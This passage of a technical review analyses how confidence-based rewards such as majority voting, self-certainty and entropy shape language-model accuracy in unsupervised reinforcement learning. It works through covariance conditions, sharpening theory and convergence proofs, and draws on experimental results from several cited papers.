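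Accuracy on the problem is $\sum_y \pi_\eta(y)\,c(y)$. As $\eta$ increases, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$, the response's advantage under the current policy. Accuracy therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathrm{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[c\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r, c).$$

Stated exactly, then, the first premise is that accuracy on the training problems starts to rise if the covariance of reward and correctness within each problem, averaged over the problems, is positive under the current policy. Some problems may have a negative covariance, as long as the others outweigh them. The calculation treats the problems as independent, as if the model had separate parameters for each one, but real models share parameters across problems.

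Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, the covariance also equals

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,c) = p^*(1-p^*)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{correct}} - \bar r_{\text{incorrect}}\big),$$

where $p^*$ is the share of responses that are correct and the two averages are the mean rewards of correct and incorrect responses. The factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ is largest when half the responses are correct. It is zero when all or none of them are, so no reward can start to improve a problem that the model never solves.

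GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, so the initial rate of improvement becomes $\rho\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and correctness within the problem. A gold reward has $\rho = 1$, so a confidence reward's initial rate of improvement is $\rho$ times the gold reward's on the same problem, or a fifth as fast when $\rho = 0.2$.

The covariance depends on average rewards, so a reward can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still lower accuracy. Suppose four correct responses each have a reward of 0.6, three incorrect ones have 0.5, and a fourth incorrect one has 1.0. The correct response has the higher reward in 75% of pairs, but the incorrect responses average 0.625, so accuracy falls. If the fourth incorrect response had a reward of 0.8 instead, the incorrect responses would average 0.575 and accuracy would rise at first. A strong enough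 tilt would still concentrate the policy on that response.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, also criticize judging rewards by how often they rank two responses correctly. This ranking accuracy counts every error equally, but they prove, for a simplified policy and a single prompt, that a wrong reward for a very improbable response has a negligible effect on training. They designed measures that weight errors by the harm they are expected to do. These usually predicted a model's performance after training better than ranking accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

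Their analysis also shows how the idealized tilt differs from ordinary policy-gradient training. In the simplest version of their setting, each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The tilt changes each logit in proportion to the response's advantage, whereas the policy gradient changes it in proportion to the advantage times the response's current probability. Under the policy gradient, accuracy therefore changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(\pi A, c)$ instead of $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)$, which gives common responses more influence and rare ones less. As a result, a reward that favours a rare correct response can improve accuracy less than $\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)$ suggests.

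Within-problem correlation has been useful for a different kind of reward. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. The same small model graded the stories, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert. To choose between sets of grading instructions, they correlated the advantages from the small model's grades with those from the expert's grades within each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Written criteria with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better stories. When they gave the small model examples of expert grading instead, the initial correlation could also be high, but the grades rose at the expense of quality sooner. A correlation measured at the start is less informative about later updates than about the first ones.

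### Majority voting and the 20% threshold

For majority voting, the covariance depends on whether the most frequent answer is correct. Let $p_m$ be the majority share, the probability that a response gives that answer, and assume enough rollouts for the vote to find it reliably. If the majority answer is right, a response has a reward of 1 exactly when it is correct, so $p^* = p_m$ and the covariance is $p_m(1-p^*)$. If the majority answer is wrong, no response is both rewarded and correct, so the covariance is $-p_m p^*$.

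If the majority answer to a problem has a share of 0.6 and is correct, accuracy rises at the rate $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If that answer is wrong and the correct answer has a share of 0.1, accuracy falls at the rate $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. One problem of the first kind therefore offsets four of the second. In a mix of the two, average accuracy rises when more than 20% of the problems have a correct majority, even if almost 80% of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

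The asymmetry comes from how much there is to gain or lose. On a problem with a correct majority, 40% of the responses are still wrong and can become right. On a problem with a wrong majority, only 10% of the responses are correct to begin with. If the correct answer is a strong runner-up, more is at stake. With a share of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the loss on each such problem is 0.18, and the required proportion of correct majorities rises from 20% to 43%. In general, when the shares are the same on all problems of each kind, the proportion must exceed

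$$\frac{p^*}{1 - p_m + p^*},$$

where $p^*$ is the share of the correct answer on the problems with a wrong majority.

The threshold also depends on the algorithm. Suppose each answer counts as a single response with its own logit, and the third answer in the example has a share of 0.3 when the correct one has 0.1. The policy-gradient rates are then 0.094 and −0.014, and the threshold falls to about 13%. The direction on each problem does not change. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not affect the 20% threshold, because under a majority-vote reward the standard deviation depends only on the majority share, which is 0.6 on every problem here.

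Both cases of the covariance fit one formula. If $M$ is 1 when the majority is right and 0 when it is wrong, the covariance is

$$p_m\,(M - p^*).$$

When the tilt is very strong, the model always gives the majority answer, and its accuracy on the problem becomes $M$. Average accuracy then equals that of the original majority vote, so the total change is the average of $M - p^*$. The initial rate of change is the same average with each problem weighted by its majority share. Problems with a strong consensus therefore count for more early in training, and those with a weak consensus catch up later.

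Accuracy can rise and then fall for this reason alone. Suppose half the problems have a correct majority answer with a share of 0.8, and the other half have a wrong majority answer with a share of 0.3, just ahead of the correct answer at 0.25. Average accuracy starts at 52.5%, rises to about 54% because the strong majorities are correct, and then falls to 50% because half the problems have a wrong majority. The majority answers never change, so a decline in accuracy does not by itself show that the pseudo-labels have become worse.

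### Calibrated answer shares are enough

Under these assumptions, majority voting cannot lower a model's average accuracy if its answer shares are calibrated. Calibrated here means that, among problems with the same set of shares, an answer with a share of $p_a$ is correct with probability $p_a$. For example, among problems where the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first answer is correct on 60%, the second on 30% and the third on 10%.

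A single response gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, and that answer is correct with probability $p_a$. Its expected accuracy is therefore $\sum_a p_a^2$. The majority answer is correct with probability $\max_a p_a$. The first can never exceed the second:

$$\sum_a p_a^2 \;\le\; \max_a p_a \sum_a p_a \;=\; \max_a p_a.$$

With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, single responses are correct 46% of the time and the majority answer is correct 60% of the time. These accuracies are equal only if all the answers the model gives have equal shares, including the case where it always gives the same one. Accuracy initially changes at a rate of $p_m$ times the difference between the two accuracies, here $0.6 \times 0.14 = 0.084$, so it improves from the start as well as in the limit.

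This is consistent with the finding that a calibrated score can be useless within a question. In the example from Taubenfeld and colleagues, every answer to an easy question has a confidence of 0.95, even one that the model gives only once in twenty attempts. Calibrated answer shares would give that rare answer 0.05. Such shares differ between answers to the same question whenever some answers are more common than others, so they discriminate within questions as well as across them.

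However, calibration is not necessary. The table covers three sets of problems where the model's answers always have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sets differ only in how often each answer is correct.

| How often the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 answers are correct | Accuracy of single responses | Accuracy of the majority | Initial rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (calibrated) | 46% | 60% | +0.084 |
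| 30%, 0%, 70% | 25% | 30% | +0.030 |
| 30%, 70%, 0% | 39% | 30% | −0.054 |

In the second set, training helps even though the model is badly overconfident. Its most common answer has a share of 60% but is correct on only 30% of the problems. In the third set, the overconfidence and majority accuracy are the same, but training does harm because the correct answer is usually the second most common one and loses more probability. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both the accuracy of the pseudo-labels and how often the model gives the correct answer when it is not the majority.

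Underconfidence can be harmless too. If the majority answer is always correct but has a share of only 0.3, the shares are far from calibrated, yet training can still raise accuracy from 30% to 100%.

Training destroys the calibration it benefits from. A calibrated model that at first splits its responses among three answers in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 ends up always giving the first answer, which is still correct on only 60% of such problems. Its accuracy rises from 46% to 60%, but its confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, and the majority vote is no longer better than a single response.

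### The generation–verification gap

The difference between majority accuracy and single-response accuracy is one case of a more general quantity, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the generation–verification gap. They study methods in which a model produces several responses, scores them itself, and then learns to imitate the responses with higher scores. If $w(y)$ is the weight that the score gives to response $y$, the gap is the accuracy of the reweighted responses minus the accuracy of the original ones. For a single problem this works out as

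$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,c]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[c] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, c)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

With $w = e^{\eta r}$, the gap is the total change in accuracy under a tilt of strength $\eta$. For small $\eta$, it is roughly $\eta$ times the covariance of reward and correctness. Song and colleagues point out that a positive correlation between weight and correctness on every prompt guarantees a positive gap. Training can improve overall accuracy even if the correlation isn't positive on every prompt, since gains on some prompts can outweigh losses on others.

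If the weight is 1 for responses that agree with the majority and 0 for the rest, the gap is majority accuracy minus single-response accuracy, the two accuracies that Shafayat and colleagues compare to define the gap. The gap is 5 percentage points in the second row of the last table and −9 in the third.

Song and colleagues name two further conditions for improvement. The responses to a problem must differ in quality, which corresponds to the factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ in the covariance, and the trained model must closely reproduce the reweighted distribution. If the model's accuracy falls short of that distribution's by at most $\varepsilon$, the improvement is at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. The calculations above set $\varepsilon$ to zero, so they assume the second condition holds.

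The gap compares two sets of responses from the same model, so it also excludes some gains unrelated to judging answers. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K responses that the models themselves had judged correct. Accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models also learned to put answers in the required format.

A model can be fairly accurate and have almost no gap. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept those the model rated most likely to be correct. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and keeping only the top 20% of its responses raised accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. Song and colleagues suggest that answering such a question depends on having learned the fact,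 and that a model that hasn't learned it is no better at recognizing the right answer than at producing it.

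## What confidence rewards do on a single problem

The covariance condition determines whether accuracy on a problem initially rises or falls. The second premise, that training raises the probability of the answers it rewards, must also hold over hundreds of further updates. The mathematics is simplest if we treat one problem as the only one the model has to learn. Theory and experiments on single problems largely support the premise and show how much of the behaviour of real training runs the premise can explain.

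### Multiplying the odds

He and colleagues apply the exponential tilt from the covariance calculation to a majority-vote reward, with strength $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Before rescaling, every response that reaches the majority answer gains the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the majority answer has probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

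The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, which is 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. If the majority answer has probability 0.60, its odds are 1.5. One update raises the odds to 4.08, a probability of 0.80. A second update raises the probability to 0.92, a third to 0.97, and a fourth to 0.99. The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is correct. If it is wrong and the correct answer has the remaining 0.40, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.20 after one update and 0.08 after two.

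The probability keeps rising only because each round takes the current policy as its new reference. If the reference stayed at the original model and the majority answer did not change, the second round would give 0.80 again. A KL penalty with a fixed reference therefore stops the model short of certainty, but the limit is very close to 1 in practice. With the KL weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied by about 72 billion. He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default, so $\beta$ in their theory is best read as the size of an idealized step.

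### Whether the probability reaches 1

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues states that under repeated majority-vote updates $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, with the remaining error $1-p$ shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update. In the limit the model gives only responses that end in the initial majority answer, and their probabilities relative to one another are the same as at the start. The model can therefore still reason in varied ways, but it always reaches the same answer. The theorem has two assumptions:

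- A1: the majority answer never changes.
- A2: its probability rises at every update.

A2 is too weak to support the conclusion. The sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875, ..., in which each increase is half the previous one, rises forever but never passes 0.70. This matters because real training takes a single gradient step per round, which moves only part of the way to the optimum.

The proof in the appendix replaces A2 with a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction $\eta_{\min} > 0$ of that distance. If update $k$ covers a fraction $\eta_k$, the error $\epsilon = 1-p$ follows

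$$\epsilon_{k+1} = \epsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)(1-\epsilon_k)}{\alpha-(\alpha-1)\epsilon_k}\right), \qquad \alpha = e^{1/\beta}.$$

Under the stronger assumption, $p$ converges to 1 geometrically, but usually more slowly than the theorem states. Once the error $1-p$ is small, each update multiplies it by about $1-\eta_k(1-e^{-1/\beta})$, which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only for full steps ($\eta_k = 1$). With $\beta = 1$, raising the probability from 0.60 to above 0.99 takes five updates with full steps and about 60 with steps that cover a tenth of the distance.

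The proof also mistakenly treats this late rate as a bound that holds from the start. In the worked example, the first three full steps leave 49%, 42% and 39% of the error, all above the 37% bound. This is easy to repair, because the error only falls and so the multiplier always stays below some constant smaller than 1.

Whether A1 holds depends on the number of rollouts. He and colleagues justify it by the law of large numbers, but their usual runs used only eight rollouts per problem. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a majority vote among eight rollouts picks the less likely answer in 29% of cases, with ties broken at random. In those cases, the update pushes the model in the opposite direction from the one the theorem predicts.

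To test both assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on each of four MATH500 problems separately for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers started with shares of 7% to 15%. Their shares rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by the end, and no majority answer changed. This is good evidence for the second premise, but weaker evidence that A1 holds in ordinary runs, where the vote is much noisier.

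### Decided and undecided problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average update without assuming A1. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, + and −, the model gives + with probability $p$, and three rollouts vote. A rollout that answers + is in the majority unless both others answer −, so its expected reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. A rollout that answers − has an expected reward of $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$. REINFORCE then changes the log-odds of +, which are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at an average rate proportional to

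$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This drift is the covariance between the reward and answering +, just as the initial change in accuracy was the covariance between the reward and being correct.

| Probability of + | Chance that the three rollouts disagree | Drift $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 72% | 0.048 |
| 0.79 | 50% | 0.096 (maximum) |
| 0.90 | 27% | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.010 |

On a problem where $p$ is one half, the average push is zero, but this balance is unstable. If random sampling moves $p$ slightly to either side, the next push tends to move it further in the same direction. When a model is equally likely to give a correct and an incorrect answer, chance largely determines which of the two it ends up giving every time. A1 is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model is least sure.

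The drift shrinks again on a decided problem because little probability is left to move. For groups of three, Ding shows that subtracting the group's average reward or using GRPO changes only the speed of the drift, which becomes $\frac{2}{3}F$ or $\sqrt{2}F$ respectively. With either method, unanimous votes don't change the model, and about 97% of votes are unanimous at $p = 0.99$.

In Ding's equation, this fading also rules out the claimed geometric rate. The probability still approaches 1, but more slowly than any geometric sequence. Near certainty, the error shrinks at a rate proportional to its square, so going from 1% to 0.5% takes twice as long as going from 2% to 1%. Each update covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance than the last, which violates the stronger form of A2. In the four-problem test, the error fell faster than the equation predicts, by a factor of 11 to 44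 over the last 30 steps. The large groups probably helped, because 1,024 rollouts nearly always include at least one with a different answer, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when such rollouts are rare.

### Sharpening towards the most likely response

The idea that self-training concentrates a model on what it already prefers has an earlier and more general theory. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the word sharpening for any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher score from the model itself. Their theorems take as the score the total log-probability of a response under the original model, which stays fixed during training. With this reward, the KL-penalized optimum is

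$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

If a model has three possible responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, setting $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. Setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the first response's probability to 99.6%.

Likelihood sharpening drives the model towards its most likely single response, which may not contain the most common answer. Suppose one response, with probability 0.30, ends in 12, and four differently worded responses, with probability 0.175 each, all end in 15. Majority voting amplifies the model's existing preference among answers, so it drives the model towards 15, which has 70% of the probability. Likelihood sharpening drives it towards 12 because it amplifies the existing preference among individual responses.

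Huang and colleagues explain why a model might gain from learning something its own probabilities already contain. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response can be intractable, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss it. For example, if a response starts with "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4, and "a" has three equally likely endings while "b" has only one, then each response starting with "a" has probability 0.2 and the one starting with "b" has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding still chooses "a" first, so it misses the most likely response. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most likely response once that response has a probability above one half, so training only needs to sharpen the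 model to that point.

Their other theorems concern how many samples this takes. They call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives the most likely response with probability at least $1-\delta$. The main quantity is the coverage coefficient, the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the original probability of the most likely response. A model that gives that response once in a thousand attempts on every prompt has a coefficient of 1,000. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient.

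Sampling many responses to each prompt and fine-tuning on the most likely one comes close to that minimum. A reinforcement-learning method also works if the most likely response leads every other by a clear margin. Nearly tied responses earn nearly equal rewards, and the number of samples in the method's guarantee grows with the inverse square of the margin. Both guarantees assume that the model can represent the distribution that training aims at. Under these conditions, they support the second premise, that training can reach the responses the reward favours.

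None of these theorems shows that the most likely response is correct. Huang and colleagues call the usefulness of that response a tacit assumption, and their experiments give it mixed support. They sampled 50 responses per question, kept the most likely one and compared its accuracy with that of greedy decoding, for seven models on six tasks. The figures in the 2025 conference version show higher accuracy in 24 of the 42 combinations and lower accuracy in 18, with relative changes from a loss of 15% to a gain of 127%. Huang and colleagues also show that correct responses by Phi-3.5-Mini to MATH problems had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. That comparison pools all the problems, so some of the difference may arise because responses to easy problems have higher log-probabilities than responses to hard ones.

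He et al. try to extend their convergence result from voting to the certainty-based rewards. Their proof sketch requires the more probable of two responses to always have the higher reward. Raw probability meets this requirement, but average log-probability and token entropy do not. In the earlier four-token example, response A had a probability of 0.49 and response B had 0.41, yet A scored lower on both averages. They leave self-certainty out of the argument and say it needs a separate analysis. Training on average log-probability, token entropy or self-certainty may still raise the probability of whichever response scores highest, but the theory does not establish that the model settles on the response that was most probable before training.

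### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

To see what a certainty-based reward does to individual problems, He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, another small Alibaba model, on each of them separately. The reward was the average log-probability of the response. Each run lasted 100 epochs on its one problem, with eight rollouts at a time and REINFORCE as the algorithm. During training they recorded whether the greedy answer was correct, how confident the model was, and whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct. They describe four patterns, illustrated with eight of the problems:

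| Pattern | Examples | Greedy answer at the start | Highest-reward rollout during training | Greedy answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success amplified | 3 | Correct | Correct throughout | Correct |
| Failure amplified | 2 | Wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong to correct | 2 | Wrong | Mostly correct | Correct |
| Correct to wrong | 1 | Correct | Alternately correct and wrong | Wrong |

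The greedy answer went from wrong to correct on two of the 25 problems and from correct to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in a preference it had from the start. He et al. conclude that training amplifies existing preferences and seldom corrects them.

The three changes are consistent with sharpening. Greedy decoding does not always find the highest-scoring response, so a model's greedy answer can start out wrong even when its highest-scoring rollouts are correct. On both problems that changed from wrong to correct, the final answer was the one the reward favored, as the second premise predicts.

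Training changed whether the model's greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Accuracy on sampled responses can improve without such a change. If the greedy answer is correct but only 60% of sampled responses are, sharpening can raise that share to 100%. The count comes from one small model and only 25 problems. The runs also used no majority vote, so they illustrate the general mechanism but do not test Theorem 1 directly.

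### A plateau with the errors made certain

If every problem behaved as Theorem 1 describes and had no effect on the others, accuracy would level off at the accuracy of the initial majority vote, as it does under a very strong tilt. For example, if the initial majority answer is correct on 640 of 1,000 problems, training might raise accuracy from 50% to 64%, but no further.

On the other 360 problems, the model would give a wrong answer every time. This is a loss even though average accuracy has gone up. If the correct answer originally had a 25% share on one of these problems, eight attempts would have had a 90% chance of including it at least once, but after training they would have no chance. Later training with gold rewards could not recover the answer either, because the model would never produce a correct answer for the reward to reinforce.

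The account also implies a lower bound on average accuracy, because the share of correct responses only rises on problems with a correct majority. If half of the problems start with a correct majority whose share is 0.8, those problems alone keep average accuracy at 40% or more throughout training. Accuracy can dip, or settle below its starting point if too many majorities are wrong, but it cannot approach zero unless the model started with almost no correct majorities.

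He and colleagues nevertheless attribute collapse to the theorem's amplification acting on misaligned confidence. Amplified errors explain why wrong answers become certain, but not why a model would start to fail problems it used to get right, as happened in some long runs. Ding similarly objects that a theory of single problems doesn't explain why a model's answers to all problems should move towards one common answer.

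In one check, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, took the majority votes once, and then made 1,024 updates with the resulting rewards held fixed. The majority-vote reward reached 1, which they take to confirm that training can reach the predicted optimum, but accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. The pseudo-labels never changed, so they could not have deteriorated, and the theory doesn't cover benchmark problems the model wasn't training on. The damage must have come from parameters that the problems share, perhaps made worse by so many updates on old rollouts. He and colleagues define the majority-vote reward as agreement among rollouts, so a value of 1 could also mean that the rollouts agree on answers other than the initial majority.

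Accuracy can also exceed the predicted plateau. He and colleagues compared two models after majority-vote training with votes among 1,024 responses from the same models before it:

| Model | Majority vote before training | Single responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but *TTRL* reports 68.1% for the 7B model on AMC. On both benchmarks, the majority vote before training had stopped improving well before 1,024 responses, so sampling more responses would not close the gap. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to correct during training, contrary to A1. No majority answer changed in the four-problem test, which used a separate model for each problem. This suggests that both the rise above the plateau and the fall below it happen because problems affect one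 another through shared parameters, which the fourth premise covers.

The single-problem account also implies that confidence becomes less informative with training. Before training, the majority share can help to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Suppose it is 0.8 when the majority answer is correct and 0.3 when it is incorrect. After ten of the idealized updates with $\beta = 1$, both shares exceed 0.999, and sixteen rollouts all agree more than 99.8% of the time on either kind of problem. The share is still larger for correct answers, but detecting the difference would take tens of thousands of samples.

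Unanimous agreement then no longer indicates that an answer is right. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang and colleagues leave out prompts on which all the model's sampled answers are the same, since these typically offer no useful learning signal.

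## How the correlation depends on the problems and the model

A confidence reward adds no outside information about which answers are right. If the model's confident answers tend to be correct, it must have acquired that tendency in earlier training, and the tendency's strength depends on what the model learned then and which problems it now has to solve.

### What pretraining does for confidence

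Most of the tendency for confidence to track correctness comes from pretraining. For each token of text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some recognisable kind of context the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, but the first follows 60% of the time and the second 40%. The average loss is 0.696. Lowering the first token's probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, the minimum. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, which makes them calibrated token by token.

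In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this carries over to answers. They found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that calibration improved with model size. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so the task is close to what pretraining optimizes.

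Confidence rewards need more than that, because many different responses can end in the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share, which is the majority share, as the confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. The researchers propose that if a model gives some answer too often, a small, easily learned adjustment would reduce its loss, so pretraining removes the error. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its responses will divide among the possible answers. It usually can't when it reasons step by step, and in the experiments, models that reasoned this way were no longer well calibrated.

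Nearly all training with confidence rewards uses step-by-step reasoning, so this theory doesn't guarantee calibrated answer shares where they would be most useful. Majority voting can work without calibrated shares if the majority answer is correct more often than a single response.

Post-training can also make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a calibration error on part of MMLU of 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar effect in a model trained on human feedback, but corrected most of it by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Raising the temperature does not change the order of the options, so this kind of post-training may make a model overconfident without making it much worse at ranking answers, and ranking matters more than calibration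 when confidence is used as a reward.

### Easy problems and hard problems

Sampling more responses makes a majority vote more likely to select the model's most common answer to a problem, whether that answer is right or wrong. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?*, showed that on a mixture of easy and hard questions the accuracy of a vote can therefore rise and then fall as the number of responses grows.

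Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one 80% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half. A single response is correct 62.5% of the time. With a majority vote over nine responses, accuracy rises to about 98% on the easier problems and falls to 38% on the harder ones, for an average of 68%. With 101 votes, the average falls to about 58%, and it approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. At first, the gain on the easier problems outweighs the loss on the harder ones, but accuracy on the easier problems soon nears 100% while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling.

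He and colleagues report a slight decline of this kind in a small model's vote accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 28.1% with two votes, 38.4% with 32 and 37.3% with 1,024. The 7B version, for which the same problems are easier, kept improving, from 33.2% to 50.8%.

Repeated sharpening has a similar effect to adding votes, because it moves the model towards always giving its most common answer. So the difficulty of the training problems ought to matter more for majority voting than for gold rewards. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, trained the same models on two sets of mathematics problems, which makes the comparison possible. One was MATH, with 7,500 problems. The other was DAPO-14k, about 14,100 problems from the English part of the harder DAPO set. These are the accuracies on MATH500:

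| Model | Before training | Gold, on MATH | Majority vote, on MATH | Gold, on DAPO-14k | Majority vote, on DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 86.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2% | 47.0% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 42.8% |

With gold rewards, all three models improved more from training on the harder DAPO-14k problems than from training on MATH, but with majority voting they improved less. Voting produced between 73% and 97% of the gain from gold rewards on MATH, and between 18% and 44% on DAPO-14k.

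Certainty-based rewards behaved differently. With the entropy reward, each model's MATH500 accuracy differed by no more than a point between the two training sets. With self-certainty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.6% after training on MATH, barely above its starting point, and 68.4% after training on DAPO-14k, below its starting point. The entropy reward might be stable because it doesn't depend on a pseudo-label, so a wrong majority answer can't directly distort it, though part of its gain could also have come from format changes that any training set would teach.

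DAPO-14k is larger as well as harder, and the runs on it lasted 300 to 330 updates instead of 170 to 220, so some of the difference could come from longer training. Shafayat and colleagues provide a partial check. At 16 problems per update, their model peaked on DAPO after 400 to 600 updates, within its first pass through the data. On the easier MATH problems, it collapsed only after about 1,500 updates, or more than two passes. The decline therefore came after fewer updates on the harder set.

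They then trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. They tried selecting these by how often the original model answered correctly, which requires labels, and by the size of the majority share, which doesn't. With either selection, accuracy was still rising after three passes. Three passes through a third of the problems take about as many updates as one pass through all of them, so on the full set the decline would have begun well before that point. Final accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with gold rewards on all of DAPO.

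Selection by majority share is informative about premise 1 because it works only if a large majority is more likely to be correct than a small one, which is a correlation across problems. All these runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with unusually strong mathematical training.

### When the popular answer is wrong

Pretraining teaches a model the errors in its training text along with the facts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the popular falsehoods better. On questions like these, confidence can be negatively correlated with correctness, and modeling the text better or taking a majority vote over more sampled answers doesn't fix the problem.

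The damage from popular errors depends on how the model's other answers are distributed. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, measured this damage in a controlled experiment. They used gold rewards on up to 2,048 problems but, for a randomly chosen fraction $\gamma$ of them, replaced the reference answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Setting $\gamma$ therefore controls how many problems reward the popular error.

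With up to 30% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy stayed close to that from training on clean labels in most settings. Qwen models trained on mathematics or science kept their gains even at 70% corruption. Llama models trained on the same subjects, and Qwen models trained on graph puzzles, got worse from 50% onwards.

The covariance condition gives a reason to expect trouble no earlier than 50%. Let $p^*$ be the share of correct responses to a problem and $q$ the share of the most frequent wrong answer. If the label is correct, accuracy initially rises at the rate $p^*(1-p^*)$. If the label is that wrong answer, accuracy falls at the rate $q\,p^*$. For problems with the same shares, the two effects balance when

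$$\gamma = \frac{1-p^*}{1-p^*+q}.$$

Since $q$ can't exceed $1-p^*$, the balance point is at least 50%, and it equals 50% when all the wrong responses give the same answer. If half the responses are correct and 20% give the most common wrong answer, the balance point is 71%. The 50% minimum also holds for a mixture of problems and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

By this calculation, models whose errors are scattered should tolerate more bad labels than models that keep making the same mistake. Rahman and colleagues don't report $q$, so their results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. They report that Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so Llama learned to produce the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones.

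Errors from real majority votes are usually less harmful than these planted ones because they fall mainly on problems where few responses were correct. A random replacement can also affect a problem that the model mostly solves.

### Mathematics, science and graph puzzles

Differences between subjects might only reflect differences in difficulty. Rahman and colleagues made this less likely by choosing the training problems separately for each model. They sampled 16 responses per problem, dropped every problem that the model always or never solved, and drew evenly from the remaining levels of difficulty. They chose three subjects that they expected to be progressively less common in pretraining text: mathematics, science, and discrete puzzles on graphs.

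They then trained on 1,024 problems with confidence rewards and no labels. Majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed to a single output after 500 updates. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. These results are much less favourable than those of the first papers on confidence rewards, probably in part because the runs were long and the selection had removed every problem the model could solve reliably.

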